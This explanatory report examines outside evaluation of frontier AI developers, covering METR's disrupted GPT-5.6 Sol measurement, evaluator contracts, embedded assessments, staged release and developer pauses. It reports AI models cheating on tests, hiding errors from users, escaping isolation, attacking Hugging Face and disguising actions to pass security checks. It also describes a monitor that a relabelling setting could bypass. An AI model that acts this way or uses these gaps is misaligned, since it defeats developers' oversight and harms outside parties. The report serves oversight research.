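In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score the cheating, and its estimate depended almost entirely on that choice:

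- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- more than 270 hours if it counts as success;
- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with a plausible range from 13 hours to 11,400.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. More runs would have narrowed the range without settling how to count the cheating.

METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own figures, so readers of the system card need to know that METR's independent measurement had failed.

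### Objections and replies

A developer that chooses its testers can leave out the ones most likely to embarrass it. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an invited evaluator can still publish harsh findings. But outsiders don't see which evaluators a company stopped inviting, or which tests an evaluator avoided to get invited back. Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups which designed their own tests but relied on others for infrastructure were at most partly independent. A developer could reduce some of this suspicion by publishing, for each launch, whom it invited, who declined, and why. Government institutes and research after release are a further check.

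Payment raises a similar worry. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses this. METR takes no pay but accepts free use of models. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular result, but an evaluator may still want next year's contract. Even without pay, METR needs the developer to give it access to the next model. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that evaluators need a viable business model.

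A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that no developer pays its own evaluators directly. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. Since the Forum belongs to the developers, the fund would need rules to keep them from choosing the evaluators.

The current confidentiality terms are harder to defend. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The contracts require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and they treat work done with unreleased models as confidential. An evaluator who tested a low-refusal version would therefore need permission to publish even after the public version came out. If OpenAI decided not to release a model at all, the public might never learn what outsiders had found.

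OpenAI has used this power sparingly, at least with METR. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR cut from its public report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check a report for secrets, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6's risks that depended on non-public information. A better contract would let the developer remove only trade secrets and dangerous details, set a deadline for removing them, and let the evaluator disclose that the developer had removed something.

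Staff may also withhold information from outside evaluators out of fear. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, staff who worry about such contact are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

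Some results also arrive too late to affect a launch. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but ran its attacks on the released product, so people were already using it when CAISI found the flaws. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 appeared one and three months after the model's release. Late findings can still lead to fixes, and a one-day repair limits the damage. For hazards that a developer can't reverse, it is better to share results as they come in. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before launch, which is enough time to adjust a filter or postpone the launch but probably not to retrain the model. AISI avoided much of the problem by starting months before either launch.

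Finally, a company can use an evaluator's name as an endorsement. A system card that mentions five respected groups looks reassuring even if one had four days for testing and another reached no conclusion. METR warned readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 as "robust formal oversight". Where appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that readers can see its findings in context. A developer could help by printing each evaluator's main reservation next to its name.

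### A three-week engagement

Suppose a developer invites four biology specialists to test a new flagship model for 15 working days, or 60 person-days. Fifteen days is less than the 20 in the EU's example, so the team should choose a narrow task. The specialists will compare the model's ability to solve laboratory problems with its predecessor's, and test whether the safeguards stop novices from getting help with known biological threats.

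The developer and the evaluators should agree on terms before the first day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these terms cover access, security, independence and legal protection. Here, the developer promises a low-refusal version of the model, its written reasoning and word probabilities, and the final version by day 12. It also names an executive who must reply in writing to any serious finding before launch. The evaluators keep the right to publish their conclusions and to say so if their access was inadequate.

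| Working days | Work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Confirm which versions the team has; repeat old tests on the previous model to check the setup | 8 |
| 3–6 | Test the low-refusal version and read transcripts for refusals, cheating and signs of test awareness | 16 |
| 7–10 | Attack the version with full safeguards | 16 |
| 11 | Give the developer interim findings and discuss fixes | 4 |
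| 12–13 | Attack the final version, using new prompts | 8 |
| 14–15 | Write the report while the developer checks it for secrets | 8 |

The team should report a universal jailbreak as soon as it confirms one, without waiting for day 11. If the final version is late, the retest and the report will be late too, and the developer should either delay the launch or launch with the biology features restricted.

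OpenAI's playbook gives a sensible list of what the report should contain: the claim the team tested, the exact version and settings, the time and computing budget, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. The team should also state who paid, what the developer withheld and what it removed.

Suppose that in the retest, the four specialists attack the final version for 64 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and 3,000 independent automated requests produce no harmful answers. The report can state both results. By the rules of three for hours and for trials, it can add that people with similar skills and methods would probably need more than about 21 hours on average to find one, and that the failure rate on similar requests is probably below one in 1,000. The 128 hours from days 7 to 10 don't count towards the final version,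 because the developer changed the safeguards afterwards. The one-in-1,000 figure also doesn't apply to attackers who adapt after each refusal.

Evaluators can report that the model scored higher or lower than its predecessor on tests of ability under the same conditions. They can't present the score as the model's limit if performance was still rising when the token budget ran out. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Evaluators also can't claim that a novice would fail in a real laboratory, since no novices were tested in one.

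If cheating or test awareness spoiled the results, the team should write that it could not reach a conclusion and explain why. Because the team tested one hazard and saw little of the company's wider protections, it should not write that the model is safe to launch. If the developer changes the model after day 13, it should state in the system card that the outside results apply to an earlier version.

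## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

A team that tests a nearly finished model for three weeks learns little about how the company used it in the months before, or about models the company never plans to release. In 2026, evaluators argued that some of the most serious risks arise from this earlier internal use and from unreleased models. Several now work as embedded evaluators, outsiders who spend weeks or months inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

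### Why testing the finished model is not enough

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were copies of a research model. OpenAI did not intend that model for production, so a pre-launch assessment would not have covered it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose lead authors work at the research nonprofit GovAI, describes similar cases elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through badly configured environments and gained access to three organisations' systems. How much damage a model can do in such a case depends on network settings, its agents' permissions, and whether anyone responds to an alert, none of which an outsider can see by sending questions to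 a checkpoint.

In March 2026, METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. The monitor covered only activity that a labelling step attributed to Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one setting gave an agent's activity a different label, and the monitor then skipped it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its systems for outsiders to test, but the real ones change so often that the copy would soon be out of date.

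Other problems appear during training. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with only the final version could measure the higher figure but couldn't look for the training tasks that caused the rise.

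Developers' own checks can miss such problems too. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a checkpoint called Hacker-Opus, although the checkpoint had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

None of this makes pre-launch testing unnecessary, though GovAI's researchers say that tests of the final version usually need no more than remote access.

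### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026, METR began its first attempt to assess whole companies. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any model's launch.

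Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also answered a detailed questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could use, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They could remove or anonymise their own information, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could leave without the public finding out any time before it approved information for the report.

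METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop in the following months.

The companies still had some influence over what METR published. METR wanted to keep good relationships with them, so it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. The freedom to publish did not extend to METR's other work. For example, OpenAI still had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

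### The first evaluators on site

The labelling flaw was found in a separate pilot, in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring agents. GovAI's researchers call the pilot the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

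OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so. This rule was stricter than those in some earlier evaluations, even though the evaluators had seen much more of the company this time.

### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

While that exercise was under way, OpenAI also let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved during the break-in. On 29 July it agreed on seven questions with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and worked together, and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or what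 its agents did to the company's own infrastructure after 13 July.

OpenAI had planned for two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited the team back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

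The extra days let the investigators correct some mistakes. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, meant a phase of a large joint project. On the third visit, after the planned end date of 31 July, they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but it could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for itself. It also could not query the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

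#### What it cost to delegate the reading

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a fast reader would need around 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set. Three people working eight-hour days for six days could have read about three transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but Wijk and colleagues write that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

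They describe three ways in which this made their conclusions less reliable:

- The agents made mistakes that took time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- They tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project was deceptive.
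- They might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign of lying but were not confident that they would have caught it.

Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Their findings about the broad course of events are probably sound, since they could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. Individual accounts of what an agent was thinking deserve more caution. Using an unrelated company's model for some of the analysis would have reduced the third problem, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems or bring the other model in.

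OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state at the start of their report that, apart from the removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

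### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they generally supported the idea.

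Agreeing on terms took longer. Reuters reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It announced an agreement with METR in mid-October.

Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't block METR's findings,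 but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

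METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic in October. A developer could pass every pre-launch test and still have less time to prepare for its next model because of this speedup.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It described the agreements as the first phase of a longer programme that also supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Most of the terms appear in company announcements quoted by thezvi.

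Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide checkpoints, training data, reports of flagged behaviour, and records of how staff intervened in training.

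METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints and records from that run and set its own priorities within it. They have also agreed in principle on a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on the review's scope.

Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work with broader access in early 2027.

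Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. To thezvi, this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but people outside OpenAI should not count it as an independent check in the same way as the other three.

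### How the terms compare with the proposals

GovAI, METR and Apollo had each published designs for this kind of work before OpenAI signed. The table compares those designs with the closest agreement at each company.

| | Proposed designs | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | GovAI: at least monitoring, limits on internal agents, and alignment. METR: alignment, control of agents, and AI's effect on the pace of research. Apollo: training runs | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
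| Duration | GovAI: continuous | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Staff interviews | GovAI: the same access as comparable employees. METR: private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest names |
| Publication | GovAI: detailed reports at least every quarter. METR: prompt reports that disclose limits and redactions | METR's own reports; no veto, narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may redact supporting evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
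| Escalation | GovAI: a named executive, then the board, and eventually a government body | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI has agreed to provide much of what Apollo Research requested in its proposal for assessing training runs. Apollo had also argued that a trusted outsider could examine sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, so it may object less than others would to redacting evidence. Readers still have to take such a conclusion largely on trust.

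The terms of METR's two agreements vary by company. At Anthropic, its staff can look across the company's risks and practices, while at OpenAI they begin with a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Escalation is the weakest point at both companies. If an embedded evaluator thinks a manager has ignored a serious warning, publishing a report months later may not help. GovAI's researchers want the warning to go first to a senior employee formally responsible for the response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and then, if the problem remains, to the board or another oversight body. They expect reporting to a government to be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary, because it gives companies a reason not to take part.

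### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

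The rules on using what employees say may matter more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team dismissed a serious alert without investigating. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Disclosing the refusal is better than saying nothing, but an engineer who knows the process may decide not to speak. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn all consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment, and getting no good answer.

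Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, and that it has set different terms for each group. thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step.

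OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says it is balancing access against security and confidentiality, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Companies also worry that evaluators could take valuable methods to a rival.

These are good reasons to start carefully. A company's chat system mixes safety discussions with personal information and business plans, and GovAI's researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to limit what an evaluator sees. They suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, in addition to the usual security controls. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. An evaluator under a similar rule could be less likely to take confidential information to a rival than an employee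 who is free to join one.

Anthropic's agreement with METR also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that its limits on access are unavoidable. OpenAI has not yet provided employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the term. It could still do so if the next phase removes the restrictions on staff interviews and covers more of the company's work.

### Access does not guarantee evidence

Even broad access may achieve little if evaluators lack the time to use it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026). He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but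 Krell notes that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

A small team can still learn a lot from a well-chosen sample. If evaluators draw 300 agent runs at random from all of a month's runs, read them competently and find no sabotage, then sabotage probably occurred in fewer than 1% of that month's runs. If the company picks the 300 runs, the evaluators can't make that estimate, however carefully they read. Evaluators should therefore report how many records they could open, who chose the sample and how much of it people read themselves.

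It is also hard to tell whether an engagement changed anything. In the best example so far, a small one, METR found a bug at Anthropic that left the work of some subordinate agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The timing makes it very likely that METR's finding caused the fix. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards that METR and Redwood found in the summer, but CNA reports that the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring at the time, so it might have found some of the flaws anyway.

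Repairing a monitor costs a company much less than stopping a training run or postponing a launch. To show that an evaluator had influenced either of the costlier decisions, the company would need to record its plan before the evaluator reported the finding, when it received the finding, and what it did instead. The evaluator should then test whether the change worked.

It would help if the company wrote down in advance how it will respond to the findings. For example, before Apollo begins, OpenAI could state that it will suspend a model's access to internal systems if Apollo finds that the model has attempted subversion. If Apollo reports such an attempt, anyone can check whether OpenAI kept its word. If Apollo finds nothing and work continues as planned, readers will know that a different result would have mattered, which is hard to tell without such a commitment.

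GovAI's researchers propose that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and why they reject the others. In early 2027, OpenAI intends to share information with Transluce on how test results affect whether it releases a model. But if Transluce still can't publish results about internal models, the public may learn least about the models OpenAI decided not to release, where an evaluation is most likely to have changed the outcome.

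## Releasing in stages and acting on what testing missed

Even a developer that answers every objection from its evaluators will still have open questions on launch day. It can settle some of them with a staged release, giving the model first to a small, monitored group and widening access as evidence comes in.

### How a staged release works

OpenAI changes its protections as a model moves from research to staff use and then to customers. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once people connect the model to real files and accounts, isolation offers less protection, so safety depends more on the model's behavior and on limits built into the product.

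Starting small limits the damage from a failure that testers missed. The number of failures before the developer stops the model is roughly

uses per day × failure rate × days until access stops.

Suppose a model wrongly deletes a user's files once in 10,000 uses, and the developer needs two days to notice and act. In that time, about four people lose their files if the model is used 20,000 times a day, compared with about 2,000 people if it is used ten million times a day.

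A small group also produces less evidence. A failure that happens once in a million uses has only about a 24% chance of appearing in two weeks at 20,000 uses a day. The first users are usually staff or vetted customers, who rarely try to build weapons, so two weeks without incident provide some evidence about accidents but almost none about misuse.

The evidence from a staged release also depends on the quality of the monitoring. If a monitor detects only one failure in ten, a bad model will look fairly good. To test the monitor before the first users get access, the developer can plant 100 known failures in the activity logs and count how many it flags.

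Before the first stage begins, the developer should write down the conditions for widening access. It might plan to expand access from 500 staff to 5,000 customers after 300,000 uses, provided that the monitor has caught at least 95 of the planted failures, staff have explained every serious alert, and testers have rerun the main tests on the current version. A date alone is a poor condition, because it can pass before anyone has used the model much.

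Someone also needs the power to roll back a release by switching off a tool, restoring the previous model or closing access altogether. This is easier if the previous model is still running and customers know from the start that they may lose access to the new one.

An assessment can go out of date even if the model itself doesn't change. A chatbot that gains a browser, or permission to work for a week instead of an hour, can do harm that nobody tested for. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise the safety reports it prepares under EU rules if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must also reconsider the reports at least every six months. At the pace of autumn 2026, OpenAI could replace its flagship twice in that time, so revisions prompted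 by changes matter more than the scheduled reviews.

### Harms a developer can't take back

Staged release works well for harms that appear early, in small numbers, and end when access ends. Examples include a coding agent that exceeds its permissions and a filter that blocks honest biologists. OpenAI might have caught the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update this way if it had treated its testers' unease as a reason not to widen access.

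Staged release is much weaker where the first failure could be catastrophic. Someone who has obtained working instructions for a pathogen keeps them after the developer closes the account, and monitoring may detect nothing more until people fall ill. For this kind of harm, the safeguards have to pass their tests before any untrusted user gets the model. The developer can also keep the release at an early stage permanently, with the riskiest biology functions available only to vetted laboratories.

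Publishing a model's weights rules out most of what staged release allows, because the developer can no longer monitor how people use the copies or recall them. The developer can host the model for a while before publishing the weights and study how people use it. But hosted users work behind filters that anyone with the weights can remove, so the developer also needs test results from a version without the filters.

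In July 2025, about a week before the planned launch, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years for a second time. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. A delay before publication is far more useful than one after it.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

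In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it gave a limited group of staff monitored access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened next.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user. This model often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, staff told it to share its results only on a company channel, but the instructions that came with the task said to post them on a public site. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted the results on the public site. In another case, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check. Controls that approve or block one action at a time did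 not stop it because each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and that training them to retain instructions helped them behave well for longer. It added a monitor that examines the whole task as it unfolds and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

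OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is among the best public examples of staged release. The company noticed the problem while few people had the model, was able to stop it, and made a change before starting again. OpenAI also reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the tests measured something relevant to safety in practice.

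The evidence for restoring access is thinner. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran or how many misses there were, and a model does not always attempt the same thing when replayed. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using. It did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model tried to get into colleagues' machines without a good reason. Tests built from past failures are also best at detecting those same failures, and a persistent model may fail in new ways.

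Having few users also did not keep all the effects inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the method, and a series of record-setting entries in the same contest built on it. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous method either.

### When the test itself does the damage

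The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models involved, and the safeguards it had just described did not cover that testing.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's compliance with the terms of its 2025 restructuring, has put the warning signs in order:

- From 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
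- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which wiped the board, and resumed its cyber tests three days later.
- The agents found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet. About 700 of roughly 1,200 took part in the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.
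- OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them, but OpenAI built the expanded system after the attack and knew what it had to find. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June, when they had some of the evidence and chose to carry on.

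Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after accidentally being run in environments without isolation, though Not For Private Gain considers the OpenAI incident arguably the most serious.

Testers need low-refusal versions of a model and extra tools to elicit its capabilities well, but these also make an escape more dangerous. A safety review between testing and launch comes too late to prevent an escape during testing, so a developer needs to stage the tests as well as the release. It can start by giving the model few tools and no network access, confirm that the monitors and the off switch work, and then add one permission at a time. An outside evaluator should do the same, and should know whom to call at the developer if the model escapes.

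Most legal duties still focus on release. OpenAI has asked California to amend its frontier AI law so that developers must also monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

### What stopping has meant in practice

Most developers' safety policies include a promise to halt, and by late 2026 there had been enough actual halts to examine. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the company's nonprofit parent, can hold back a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He said he had met no resistance.

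The two delays are better evidence than a power that nobody has used. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why they happened. Without the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the committee stopped the right models. The group also found no sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

More is known about the stops that the companies announced themselves.

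| Stop | What halted | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests | Tighter isolation and wider monitoring; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | A repaired network gap and more red teaming; training resumed without internet access |
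| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pre-training of the next model, until January; general release of new frontier models | Research with existing models | For training, changes to staffing and security; for releases, no reported date |

#### OpenAI's September pause

The September pause began when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's argument that the training was safe had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted similar work on its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. This is how a safety case should work. Permission to train depended on an assumption, so it lapsed when the assumption failed, even though the model had done little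 visible harm.

Detection had improved greatly since July. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Unlike the replay of the Hugging Face attack, this was a live run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch meant to stop the model failed.

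OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that the software running a model must get permission from this system before producing output. Output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order. If Control Room breaks down, models stop until it recovers. This default is safer because an attacker or a rogue agent cannot keep models running by disabling the system.

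OpenAI also had AI agents attack the few services it had left connected for tasks such as logging. The agents found flaws in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Fixing only the gap that the September model used would have left the other gaps open.

#### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei wrote of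 "costly delays", Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported.

Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to protect model weights from theft and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

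Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, estimate that delaying the training run by six weeks postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

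Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's group expects this wait to matter more. Its median estimate is that the rule, if it stayed in force throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group thinks that would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months, if the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

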